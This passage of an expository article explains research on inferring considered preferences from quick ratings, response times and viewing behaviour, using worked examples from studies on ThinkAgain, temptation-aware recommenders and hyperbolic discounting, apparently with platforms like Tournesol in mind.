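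If the threshold is unknown, the method recovers v/a instead of v. Sawarni and colleagues say this is enough for the usual purposes, which is true if all raters share one threshold, because every score then changes by the same factor. In simulations with eleven thresholds from 0.5 to 2.5, the squared error rose from 13.1 to 20.2 with answers alone, but only from 9.3 to 10.1 when response times were included. However, each simulation used a single threshold. In a crowd whose thresholds differ, a rater who halves her threshold will appear to have preferences twice as strong.

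### Strangers who answer once

Many datasets contain only one anonymous answer per person. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) want to find the average strength of preference among the people in such a dataset. Answers alone can give the wrong average. If 70 raters have a drift of 1 towards the cat, 30 have a drift of 4 towards the mathematics, and all have a threshold of 1, the cat wins about 62% of the votes even though the average drift is 0.5 towards the mathematics.

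Their estimator works when drift differs between raters, but all raters must share one threshold, whose value can be unknown. It codes each answer as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on how long the answer took, and takes the average. If the threshold is 1, an answer after 0.2 units of time gets a weight of 4, one after 0.5 units gets a weight of 1, and one after 1 unit gets a weight of 0.16. Echenique and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the result approaches the true average.

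The weights have no upper limit, so an accidental click after 0.02 units of time would get a weight of 49, as much as about 300 answers that took one unit each. Such quick answers practically never occur in the model, but they do on real websites. Tournesol's scoring deliberately limits the influence of any one answer, whereas this estimator gives the most influence to people who spent the least time looking.

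The estimator infers the shared threshold from the very quickest answers, because these become rarer as the threshold rises. Echenique and colleagues show that if thresholds differ, the estimate settles at the lowest one in the crowd. This can reverse the ranking of two items. Suppose there are equal numbers of the sure and the careless raters from the table, and the sure ones prefer the documentary while the careless ones prefer the clickbait. The true average drift is 1.5 towards the documentary, which also wins a plain vote by 63 to 37. With unlimited data, the estimator would apply the careless raters' threshold of 0.5 to everyone. It would estimate the careless raters' drift correctly as 1 but shrink the sure raters' drift from 4 to about 0.8, which would put the clickbait slightly ahead.

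Echenique and colleagues recommend estimating a separate threshold for each group when something observable, such as the type of task, explains the difference. They also say that small differences in thresholds do little harm. In their test on real people, 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and $10 later. The estimated trade-off between money and delay had a directional similarity of 0.998 to the correct one, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 when estimated from answers alone. This is a real improvement, although answers alone left little room for one. People also have less reason to click at random when choosing about $10 than when rating a queue of videos.

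### Telling a careless rater from a sure one

One remedy is to ask the same rater about the same pair again. The sure rater in the table would repeat her answer 99.9% of the time and the careless one 61%. With enough repeats a platform can even work out both unknowns, because the answers depend on the product of v and a, and the ratio of answers to times depends on v/a. If A is the mean answer and M the mean time,

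v = √(artanh(A) · A / M) and a = √(artanh(A) · M / A)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For the careless rater, A = 0.462 and M = 0.231, which gives the correct values of 1 and 0.5. The sure rater is harder to measure. In 100 repeats she would probably never pick the other video, and the formula would then give an infinite drift. The platform would do better to repeat pairs that she finds fairly close. It also has to space them out, or she will simply remember what she said.

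Real raters repeat their choices less often than the sure rater does. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants compared the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With ten people these figures are rough, but they suggest that a slider position already provides some of the information about preference strength that a platform might hope to get from response times.

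Another remedy is to include easy pairs as attention checks and measure how long raters take on them, since few careless raters will answer them wrongly. On a pair where everyone has a drift of 4, a rater with a threshold of 0.5 still answers correctly 98% of the time, but she takes only 0.12 units on average, while a rater with a threshold of 1 takes 0.25. When the drift is strong and the same for everyone, the average time is almost proportional to the threshold. However, a number theorist may be fast on an easy mathematics pair because her drift is much higher. The check pairs should therefore come from subjects on which raters differ little in skill.

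A platform can also compare a rater's ratio with her usual one. If her threshold stays the same, it distorts all her ratios by the same factor, so dividing by her usual ratio removes the distortion. Suppose the careless rater's usual ratio is 2 and the sure rater's is 1. The careless rater's 2 for the cat is then normal for her, while the sure rater's 4 is four times her usual ratio. Solidago already does something similar when it rescales the ratings of timid and bold slider users. The correction fails if a rater is careful in the morning and hurried at night, and it understates the preferences of people who really do have strong opinions about most videos. A few check pairs in every session would help with both problems by showing whether a rater's threshold had changed and whether it was low to begin with.

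## How can considered judgments be predicted from quick ones?

A platform that suspects many of its answers are hasty can ask a few raters to take their time, then use their answers to correct the rest. It can't ask everybody, because careful judgment takes too long. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018) gives the example of a student looking for video lectures. Clicks and likes mostly record fast judgments, but the student would rather rely on someone who had tracked down the lecturer's sources. If that takes five hours per lecture, nobody will do it for millions of lectures. It is also often unnecessary, since a quick impression is enough to reject a lecture that is inaudible or off-topic.

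Evans and colleagues propose collecting many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and training a model to predict the missing slow ones. They define fast and slow by the time taken and the use of outside information, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether the mind has two systems.

A mixture can be better value than slow answers alone. Suppose a platform can pay for ten hours of raters' time on one pair of videos, and that a quick answer takes five seconds and a considered one ten minutes. It could buy 60 considered answers. Or it could buy 54, spend the last hour on 720 quick answers, and make sure that the 54 careful raters also give a quick answer first. It then estimates what the whole crowd would say on reflection:

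estimate = slow average + β · (quick average of all 720 − quick average of the 54)

Here β is how much higher a rater's slow answer tends to be when her quick answer is one unit higher. The bracket corrects the estimate if the 54 happened to be fonder of cats than everyone else. If quick and slow answers have a correlation of 0.8, the mixture is as precise as 132 considered answers. With a correlation of 0.5 it is as precise as 70, and with 0.3 it is as precise as 59, so the platform would have done slightly better to buy the 60 considered answers. Any bias that all the quick answers share cancels out, because it is in both quick averages.

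Most pairs of videos on a large site will never get a considered answer. To correct the quick answers for those pairs, a model has to apply what it learned from pairs that do have considered answers. This works only if haste distorts answers consistently across pairs.

### Undoing a known delay

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) deliberately made paid workers go too fast. They showed workers a stream of images, each for a tenth of a second, and asked them to press the spacebar whenever they saw a dog. They also told workers in the instructions that nobody expected them to catch every dog. By the time a worker pressed the key, several other images had appeared, so the keypress landed on the wrong picture.

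The researchers could correct these mistakes because the delay was predictable. In a calibration test with 1,000 workers and patterns of coloured dots, people reacted after 378 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 92. The software uses these figures to turn each keypress into a bell curve of probability over the images shown shortly before it. If every image is equally likely to be the dog, the image that appeared 400 milliseconds before the keypress gets about 42% of the probability, the next image 30% and the previous one 18%. A single keypress therefore leaves a lot of doubt. But each worker sees the images in a different random order, so different images appear next to the dog each time, and the dog stands out when the software combines several workers' keypresses.

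Krishna and colleagues compared the fast stream with the usual method, in which three workers look at each image for as long as they like and the majority decides. They tested both on finding images of dogs, people riding motorcycles and people eating breakfast. The usual method took 5.1 seconds of work per image, while the fast stream took half a second with five workers. With either method, 97% of the images identified as matches really were matches. With five workers per image, the fast stream found only 81% of the matching images, compared with 96% for the usual method. With ten, it also found 96% and was still five times faster. It gave similar time savings when workers had to spot positive tweets, synonyms or articles on a given topic.

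The method did badly when workers had to press the key for images without a dog. At full speed they caught only 31% of these, and the researchers had to slow the stream to half a second per image to reach 90%. It also did badly on unusual examples, which made up 72% of the missed images. Krishna and colleagues warn that a collection of dog pictures made this way might have plenty of Labradors and hardly any otterhounds.

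A hasty vote for a cat video is a different kind of mistake, since it isn't a late answer about another video. But if shocking thumbnails attract hurried raters about equally strongly on every pair, a platform could subtract their effect in the same way. It would first have to measure that effect, and could do so using considered answers in place of the images with known contents that Krishna and colleagues used to calibrate their model.

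### Four considered answers

Suppose a site has quick answers for thousands of pairs of videos. For four of these pairs, it also asks raters to watch both videos, check the main claims and answer again. The table gives made-up figures for the first video's lead over the second, in Bradley–Terry points. The only videos with shocking thumbnails are the first ones in the last two pairs.

| Pair | Shocking thumbnail | Quick lead | Considered lead |
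|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Neither | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | First video | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| 4 | First video | 0.6 | −2.2 |

The site fits the formula

considered lead = b · quick lead − c · x

where x is 1 if only the first video has a shocking thumbnail, −1 if only the second has, and 0 otherwise. The values with the smallest squared errors are b = 1.5 and c = 3. The factor of 1.5 stretches the quick leads, which random error had made too small, and the 3 points remove the shared attraction to shocking thumbnails.

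The site can now correct quick judgments of a pair that nobody has considered carefully. If a clickbait video has a quick lead of 1.2 over a documentary, hurried raters pick it 77% of the time. Its predicted lead on reflection is 1.5 × 1.2 − 3 = −1.2, which means they would pick it only 23% of the time. A good video with a lurid thumbnail can still win if its quick lead is large enough. For example, a quick lead of 2.6 gives a predicted lead of 0.9 on reflection.

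Four pairs are too few in practice. If considered leads typically differed from the formula's predictions by one point, the standard error of the thumbnail correction would be about 1.1 points with four pairs and about 0.2 with a hundred pairs in the same proportions.

Collecting more pairs would not correct a distortion that the formula leaves out. If hurried raters also trust anyone in a white coat, someone has to notice this and add a term for it. The correction will also be wrong if the people who agree to spend ten minutes on a pair are mainly people who dislike clickbait, because the site would then mistake their taste for an effect of reflection. The site can largely avoid this by choosing raters at random, persuading most of them to take part, and comparing each person's slow answer with their own quick one.

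### The ThinkAgain experiment

Evans and colleagues, who worked at Oxford and an organisation called Ought, looked for existing data to test this kind of prediction but found none. Referees' scores for academic papers, for example, are slow judgments, but they don't come with the referee's first impression or a record of how long she spent on the paper. So the researchers built a web app named ThinkAgain.

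The app asked estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg or whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. It also asked whether quoted statements by American politicians and journalists were true, such as Rob Portman's statement that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the stimulus package. The correct answers to the questions about statements came from PolitiFact's professional fact-checkers. Participants answered with a probability from 0 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).

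On estimation questions, participants had 15 seconds to give a first answer, another 60 seconds to revise it, and then 180 seconds to revise it again. They weren't allowed to look anything up. For the political statements, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and the app provided a search engine. People could finish early, so some of the "slow" answers took less than half a minute.

Evans and colleagues ran a pilot with paid workers but struggled to find a payment scheme that would keep the workers from answering 50% every time or looking up the estimates. They therefore used volunteers from social media who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. On the estimation questions, 619 people gave 18,577 answers, and on the political statements, 594 people gave 7,974. A third of the answers were slow, so each estimation question had only about 2.6 slow answers on average, and each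 political statement about 1.5.

The algorithms had to predict a person's slow answer, whether or not it was correct. The researchers left many of the slow answers out of the training data to imitate a platform with mostly quick ones. In the hardest version, the training data included a slow answer for only 3% of the cases in which someone had answered a question.

They compared five methods:

- **Nearest neighbours** predicts a person's answer from the answers of people who have responded similarly before. It treats a person after 15 seconds and the same person after four minutes as two different people.
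- **Matrix factorisation** also does this, but describes each person and each question by a few hidden numbers, which it combines to predict the answer.
- **A neural network** uses hidden numbers too, and predicts how a person's answer to a question develops over time.
- **A linear version** of the network assumes that the answer changes at a steady rate.
- **Pooled regression** combines everyone's answers to the same question and follows how they change with time. It ignores both the wording of the question and who answered.

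The table gives the mean squared error of each of the five methods and, for comparison, of three simple rules. Two of these rules use the correct answers, which the methods were not given.

| Method | Estimation, all slow answers | Estimation, 3% | Politics, all slow answers | Politics, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
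| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Linear neural network | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
| Pooled regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Predict the truth with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Predict people's average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Pooled regression and matrix factorisation predicted considered judgments best, but neither did very well. Always guessing 50% gave a typical error (root mean square) of 37 percentage points on both the estimation questions and the political statements. Pooled regression reduced this to 31 on estimation, but only to 35 on politics. The neural networks, which Evans and colleagues had expected to do well, hardly beat guessing 50% on politics and didn't meaningfully beat it on estimation.

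More encouragingly, the algorithms lost little accuracy when most of the slow answers were missing. With only 3% of the slow answers, pooled regression kept about 60% of its advantage over the constant guess on estimation and 70% on politics. We would expect this if quick answers can substitute for slow ones, but also if people barely changed their answers.

The test was harder than the task most platforms would face. To keep the training and test data separate, Evans and colleagues removed the participant's own quick answer in 80% of the cases the algorithms had to predict. A website would normally have that answer, and it is probably the best single clue to what the person would say later. The results are therefore mainly about predicting someone's slow answer from other people's answers.

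Predicting the truth with certainty was far worse than always predicting 50%, because people often stayed unsure or wrong. Evans and colleagues thought that a language model that could work out the correct answers could improve the predictions. The figures support this for politics, but for estimation, pooled regression beat the rule that used the truth, at least when the regression had all the slow answers.

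A platform might not want to predict the slow answers this faithfully, because it would reproduce any mistakes people still make after eight minutes. A rater's volition is the judgment she would make if she knew the facts that matter. So for a criterion such as "reliable and not misleading", a fact-checker's verdict may predict her volition better than her own slow answer does.

### What went wrong with the data

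People gave better answers on average when they had more time, as FHI, the Oxford institute that ran the project with Ought, announced. But Evans and colleagues report that the improvement was smaller than they had hoped. They recommend tasks that need more research, where each extra bit of work makes the answer slightly better. The format may also have limited the improvement, because participants revised an answer they had already given and some may have been reluctant to abandon it.

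Prediction was also hard because many first answers were close to 50% and moved towards 0 or 1 as people thought. A quick answer of 50% doesn't show which way the person will go. In the thumbnail example, reflection always moves the score in the same direction, so a model can learn the correction from slow answers in a few cases. A shared bias can therefore be easier to correct than uncertainty.

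Individual differences were also hard to find. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two thirds were all equally skilled. An algorithm that looks for similar people can learn little from such data. Evans and colleagues suggest collecting more answers per person, adding practice questions, and asking for something richer than a probability, such as a written review.

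The algorithms also couldn't make much use of the questions themselves. There were fewer than 2,500 of each kind, and the language models the team tried on the wording tended to memorise the training examples. On a video site, a model that relies entirely on other people's answers can't predict judgments of a video that nobody has rated.

Evans and colleagues began a third task that was closer to what Tournesol does. Researchers judged how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, a question with no answer key. Too few volunteers took part for the team to analyse the results.

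Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes the project as a first step towards training fast systems to imitate careful human judgment. Ought planned to use quick answers either as noisy labels (rough substitutes for slow answers) or as a regulariser, which keeps a model's predictions from differing too much from the quick answers. It has since discontinued ThinkAgain. Language models have become far better at understanding questions since 2018, so the wording should now be much less of an obstacle. But a new study would still need people who change their minds on reflection, and enough answers from each of them to show how their judgments change.

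### Volition learning

ThinkAgain was about facts. For judgments of value, Hoang had proposed the problem of volition learning, and in 2020 he called the distinction between preferences and volitions a neglected research direction. He suggested starting from the assumption that what people say when asked is closer to their volitions than what inverse reinforcement learning infers from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goals that would best explain what somebody does.

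If a viewer watches cat videos every evening but asks the site to recommend mathematics, her viewing history is like a quick judgment and her request is like a considered one. With data from enough such viewers, a model could learn which habits people tend to disown, then guess which habits other viewers would disown without asking them. Hoang also wanted algorithms to track how uncertain these guesses are.

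*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that second-order preferences cannot be inferred from behavioural data, so a recommender that takes them seriously could hardly avoid asking its users what they want it to recommend. It uses an example from Schuster and Lazar, who imagine someone who falls for headlines about "total outrage" but would prefer not to be so inclined. Her clicks may look exactly like those of someone who is happy to read such stories. "Cannot" is slightly too strong, since someone who installs an app to block YouTube after ten in the evening reveals a second-order preference by doing so. But YouTube's own data would probably show only that she stopped watching.

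*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that people may report their preferences inaccurately when asked, and that the wording of a question can influence them. If viewers ask for mathematics because it sounds respectable, a model trained on their requests will learn what sounds respectable and may recommend it to everybody.

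The 2022 paper also describes a problem with systems that keep learning from the people they influence. Such a system's predictions may improve because its model of users has become more accurate, because the users have changed, or because the system has made their behavior more predictable. A correction based on last year's considered answers could therefore be out of date, so a platform would have to keep collecting new ones.

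Hoang's assumption is less useful on Tournesol, where every comparison is an answer to a question, even if it took two seconds. Hoang and colleagues recorded response times and slider movements there to help identify thoughtful ratings. In 2021 they had no results yet, but they hoped these records would start research on volition learning. Solidago uses neither record. Maurer, who had worked on the Tournesol paper, published *Volition Learning: What Would You Prefer to Prefer?* with Lechiakh in 2023.

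Slider movements might provide information that response times don't, since response times alone can't distinguish a sure rater from a careless one. Suppose two raters compare a mathematics video with a cat video, and each takes twenty seconds to place the slider five steps towards the mathematics video. One spends most of that time reading a text message, then drags the slider straight to its final position. The other moves it towards the cat video, stops, and brings it back across the midpoint. The second rater may have reconsidered, or she may have first moved the slider the wrong way by accident.

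A platform could find out which is more common by asking a random sample of raters the same question again a week later, with time to think and without showing them their first answer. It would then compare how often raters give the same answer again when their first answer had a crossing and when it didn't. If the rates were 80% with a crossing and 60% without, a sample of about 160 answers, half of each kind, would usually be enough to detect the difference. The platform could then add crossings to its model, provided they still improved the predictions after accounting for response time and how close the two videos were.

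The model would learn to predict answers to whatever question the platform asked in that second round. Asking again which video the site should recommend gives a considered judgment. To learn about second-order preferences, the platform would also have to ask whether the rater wants it to act on the preference behind her answer. The envious video maker might rank his rival last both times but not want the platform to act on his envy.

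## How can an algorithm model impulse and reflection in one person?

Most platforms have few considered answers to learn from, but they keep long records of what people watch, click and skip. An algorithm trained on those records learns to predict behaviour, but Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that it also learns whatever produced the behaviour, including impulse, tiredness and prejudice. To work out what people wanted, its designers have to model the mind behind the behaviour.

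Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. This works well for milk. But the owner can't stop eating Doritos once they are in front of him, so he used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces these with large bags, then orders even more of them. It predicts very accurately what he will eat, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to.

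More data on his eating would only improve the predictions. Kleinberg and his co-authors compare the situation to sonar, which records how long a sound takes to come back. A submarine commander can turn that time into a distance because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salt affect the speed of sound in water. Working backwards from data to their cause is called inversion, and it requires a theory of how the cause produces the data. For human behaviour, that theory has to come from psychology.

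The same problem arises when an algorithm learns from experts. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and an algorithm trained on their diagnoses learns those errors too. A designer could correct for tiredness if the data recorded how long each radiologist had been working, but according to the essay, no known medical algorithm does this.

*The Inversion Problem* suggests comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end or commenting on it. If one kind of article gets many clicks but few people finish it, the clicks are probably a poor guide to what readers want. Even the more deliberate behaviours are partly automatic, so counting them isn't enough. Working out what a fully deliberate choice would look like requires knowing whether the bias shrinks steadily or levels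 off as people deliberate more. Psychologists can often say which way a bias goes, but rarely how large it is at each level of deliberation.

The essay makes an argument without offering a method, but it cites a past success in web search. People click on the top results partly because of their position. Researchers measured this effect with eye-tracking, and search engines improved by allowing for it, without anyone having to understand everything else in the searcher's mind.

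### One more video

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), an earlier paper by three of the same authors, works out what happens when a well-meaning platform can observe only how long people watch. The model divides each viewer into an impulsive system and a reflective one, and treats the reflective system's preferences as the viewer's real ones. Kleinberg and his co-authors call these systems 1 and 2, but they don't rely on the disputed psychology behind the names.

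The model has four variables:

- v is the average value of a video to the viewer while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in that time.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each video that she still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that a video draws her impulsively into the next one, whether or not she still wants more.

Her visit has two phases. At first she gains v − W from each video, and this phase lasts 1 / (1 − q) videos on average. Then she has had enough, but impulse keeps her watching for another p / (1 − p) videos on average, each of which costs her W. In total,

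videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

She knows how easily she gets carried away, so if the expected benefit is negative she doesn't visit at all.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so she wants five videos on average. The table shows what happens if the site makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness p | Videos watched per visit | Benefit per visit |
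|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The site's engineers see viewing time double and then suddenly drop to zero. They can't predict the drop by looking at the number of videos she watches. If they had instead raised the span from 0.8 to 0.875 and kept the moreishness at zero, she would also have watched eight videos per visit, but with a benefit of 8 instead of 2.

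Moreishness isn't always bad, because a video that is hard to resist may also be worth more. Suppose a video's value v rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The viewer is then best off at p = 0.5, with a benefit of 6. But viewing time keeps rising until p is about 0.9, where she watches nearly fourteen videos and gains nothing.

Viewing time can also mislead without impulse. A site might replace one good tutorial with a long series of mediocre ones. With p = 0, a span of 0.9 and a value of 1.3, she watches ten videos instead of five, and her benefit falls from 5 to 3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that keeps people watching longest differs from the content that benefits them most, the longest-watched content is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value.

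A site can estimate p by asking viewers how many videos they wanted to watch. If they say five and the site knows they watched eight, setting p / (1 − p) equal to the three unwanted videos gives p = 0.75. The site can also ask people how satisfied they are after visits of different lengths. If p is greater than q, satisfaction falls with length once visits are long enough, and if q is greater, it eventually rises. Another option is to suggest a break. Viewers who are still interested will mostly carry on, so if many people leave at the break, impulse was probably keeping them there.

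These results are mathematical and describe a hypothetical viewer. The paper doesn't fit the model to real viewing data, and real people presumably don't have the same chance of being drawn in after every video.

### Who comes back?

In that model, the viewer either visits or stays away. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, find this too crude and look at how often she returns. They assume that an impulsive visit makes another visit more likely for a short time, while a useful visit has a smaller effect that lasts longer. Their formula for the rate at which she visits is

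visit rate = μ + Σ [α₁β₁ · e^(−β₁d) + α₂β₂ · e^(−β₂d)]

where the sum runs over her past visits and d is the time since each one. This is a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely. Her basic rate of visiting is μ. The first term in the brackets is the effect of impulse and the second is the effect of usefulness. For each, α is the number of extra visits that one visit directly causes on average, and β is how quickly the effect fades. The model requires β₁ to be larger than β₂.

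Suppose an evening of cat videos causes her to make 0.4 extra visits on average through impulse alone, with β₁ = 2 per day, and an evening of mathematics causes the same number through usefulness alone, with β₂ = 0.1 per day. Within the first day, the cat videos cause 0.35 visits and the mathematics causes 0.04. After the first week, the cat videos have practically no effect left, while the mathematics will still cause another 0.20 visits. Because the totals are equal, a site has to look at the timing of the visits to tell the two apart.

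The software estimates two sets of weights for each viewer, one for how strongly different features of videos appeal to her impulses and one for how useful she finds those features. It then ranks videos by usefulness alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data will separate the two sets of weights. In their experiments on synthetic data, ranking by usefulness gave users much more of what was useful to them than ranking by engagement did.

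This works on real people only if usefulness alone has a lasting effect. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave out long-term addiction, so someone who has compulsively opened the same app every day for years would look like a very satisfied user. The opposite mistake also seems possible, since a person who learns how to fix a tap from a single video may have no reason to come back.

### Doughnuts and the vegetarian café

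People may choose things they don't want because of false beliefs as well as impulse, and an algorithm that models only one of these causes may wrongly attribute choices to it. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) tried to infer preferences, beliefs and temptation together.

In their example, Alice sets off for lunch at a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which goes past a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Her route makes little sense if she wanted doughnuts all along, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, but if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

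Hyperbolic discounting can explain her walk. It means that people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and that the value rises steeply just before they get it. In the model, a reward worth U after a delay d feels like

U / (1 + kd)

where k is how impatient the person is. Suppose k = 1, the doughnuts are worth 6, the café is worth 10, and each step takes a minute. When Alice sets out, the doughnuts are four minutes away and the café six, so they feel like 1.2 and 1.4, and she heads for the café. When the doughnuts are one minute away and the café three, they feel like 3.0 and 2.5, and she stops for doughnuts.

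Economists would call Alice "naive" because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has similar preferences but is "sophisticated". She knows what will happen if she passes the doughnut shop, so she avoids it by taking a longer route to the café.

To infer preferences, the software runs this reasoning backwards. It considers many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how impatient they are, whether they foresee their own temptation and how randomly they act. The probability of each one, given the walk, is proportional to

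P(walk | person) × P(person)

Two explanations for Alice's choice remain likely: she acts very randomly, or she is naive and values the café somewhat more than the doughnuts. If she valued the café much more, she would have resisted the doughnuts. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, her detour could also mean that she wanted noodles, did not know the shop was closed, and settled for the café.

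In another example, a person eats at the doughnut shop twice and takes the long way round to the café once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as a random error. Evans and colleagues' model assigns a 59% probability to her preferring the café, because someone who liked doughnuts better would have had no reason to make the detour.

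They compared these conclusions with those of human observers. In one experiment, 120 people who had seen the walker go to the café twice before rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In a second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's without seeing the earlier walks or knowing whether the walker had the facts right. The three explanations people gave most often also scored highest in the model. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation both in people's answers and in the model.

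In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% of them thought that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the model's 59%, but the 59% is the model's confidence in that conclusion, while the 54% is the share of people who reached it. They also give the 54% a margin of error of 7 points. If each person gave one answer, the usual 95% margin for 50 people is 14 points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

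The walkers were also fictional and had no real preferences to infer, so the experiments show only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. People who guess that somebody "really" wants vegetables may be relying on their own views about healthy food, much as liberals and conservatives disagreed about which desires belonged to a man's true self. Evans and colleagues recognise the problem and call for another standard for judging such algorithms.

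### Viewers who try to train the algorithm

So far, the person does what she likes and the algorithm estimates what she wants. But many people know that a site learns from their behavior, and they may skip a video they would enjoy to avoid seeing more like it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead a viewer has to think for skipping to be worthwhile.

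In his model, viewers decide whether to start a video by reflection and how long to watch it by impulse. The site's algorithm recommends whatever brings the most viewing time. Suppose our viewer would watch the cat video for twenty minutes and the mathematics video for ten, but gains 3 from the cat video and 4 from the mathematics. To make the cat video the worse choice for the algorithm, she has to refuse it more than half the time, and she forgoes a gain of 3 each time she does.

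Her task is harder if most other viewers love cats, because the algorithm then needs strong evidence that she is different. When occasional refusals can't change the recommendations, she has to refuse every cat until the algorithm gives up on them. This is worthwhile only if she looks ahead by more than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

recommendations, where r(b) is what she gains from the better video and r(a) what she gains from the tempting one. Here that is 4 / (4 − 3) = 4. If she is more short-sighted, she watches every cat and the algorithm keeps sending them. If the cat were worth only 1 to her, she would have to look ahead by just 1.3 recommendations, so steering takes the most foresight when the tempting video is nearly as good as the better one.

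A button for showing a lack of interest makes it easier for her to tell the algorithm what she wants, because she doesn't have to refuse every cat. If the slight annoyance of clicking lowers her utility by 0.1, the button reduces the required horizon from 4 to 2.6. The button works because viewers who are happy with cats have no reason to put up with this annoyance, so a click is good evidence that she isn't one of them.

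Shirali's results are theoretical. They assume that viewers know what each video is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of viewer behaves. They still point to a problem for the other models in this section. If a viewer skips cat videos to train the algorithm, a model that treats each skip as a sign of dislike will underestimate how much she likes them.

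The site could also do some of the work for her. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, combine two recommenders. One, called PutIn, earns a point whenever the user accepts a recommendation, and the other, PutOut, earns a point when the user avoids the content and loses one when use is prolonged. They tested the pair on simulated users who learn by trial and error, with a habitual part and a planning part. A user's estimate of how good an action is combines the two:

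value = β · planned value + (1 − β) · habitual value

Suppose opening the app has a habitual value of 8 and a planned value of −2, and both values are 0 for going for a walk. The user goes for the walk only if β, the weight on planned values, is above 0.8.

Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommenders were designed only to increase use and most of the content was addictive, most simulated users became addicted. Adding PutOut helped, but many users eventually left the platform. Results were best when both recommenders learned from every interaction, which made moderate use more stable and greatly reduced addiction. However, the researchers decided beforehand which states were healthy, so the system never had to infer what a user wanted.

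### Adding ratings

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, come closest to the data that a rating site collects. They give every item two values for each user: u is its enrichment, or what she genuinely wants from it, and v is its temptation. When she decides what to watch, she picks the item with the highest choice score, and when she rates an item afterwards, her rating depends on a feedback score:

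choice score = λ_C · u + (1 − λ_C) · v

feedback score = λ_F · u + (1 − λ_F) · v

The weights λ_C and λ_F lie between 0 and 1. Anwar and colleagues assume that λ_F is larger, because people usually think more when they rate something than when they choose what to watch. Ratings are therefore a better guide to enrichment than choices, but they still partly reflect temptation. In the table, λ_C is 0.3 and λ_F is 0.8.

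| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat video | 1 | 5 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics proof | 4 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Lively mathematics explainer | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Scrolling on another site | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

The user rates the proof highest, but if the site recommends only the proof, she leaves to scroll elsewhere and gains nothing. If it recommends only the cat, she watches it and gains 1. The best recommendation is the explainer alone, from which she gains 3. Adding the cat would make her worse off, because she would choose it over the explainer. One of the authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight with little else to do.

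If the site knew both weights and both scores, it could work out the two values. The cat's feedback score is 2 points below its choice score. Dividing that gap by the difference between the weights (0.5) gives 4, the amount by which its temptation exceeds its enrichment. In practice the site has to estimate all of this. Anwar and colleagues report that their recommender beat others that ignored temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings by real people. But stored ratings can't show what those people would have watched if they had received the new recommendations.

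On Tournesol, the assumption about the weights may not hold. A rater who drags the slider after two seconds is hardly thinking harder than someone choosing what to watch. If λ_F were only 0.35, the cat's feedback score would be 3.6 and the proof's about 2.1, so she would rate the cat higher as well.

### What would change for comparisons?

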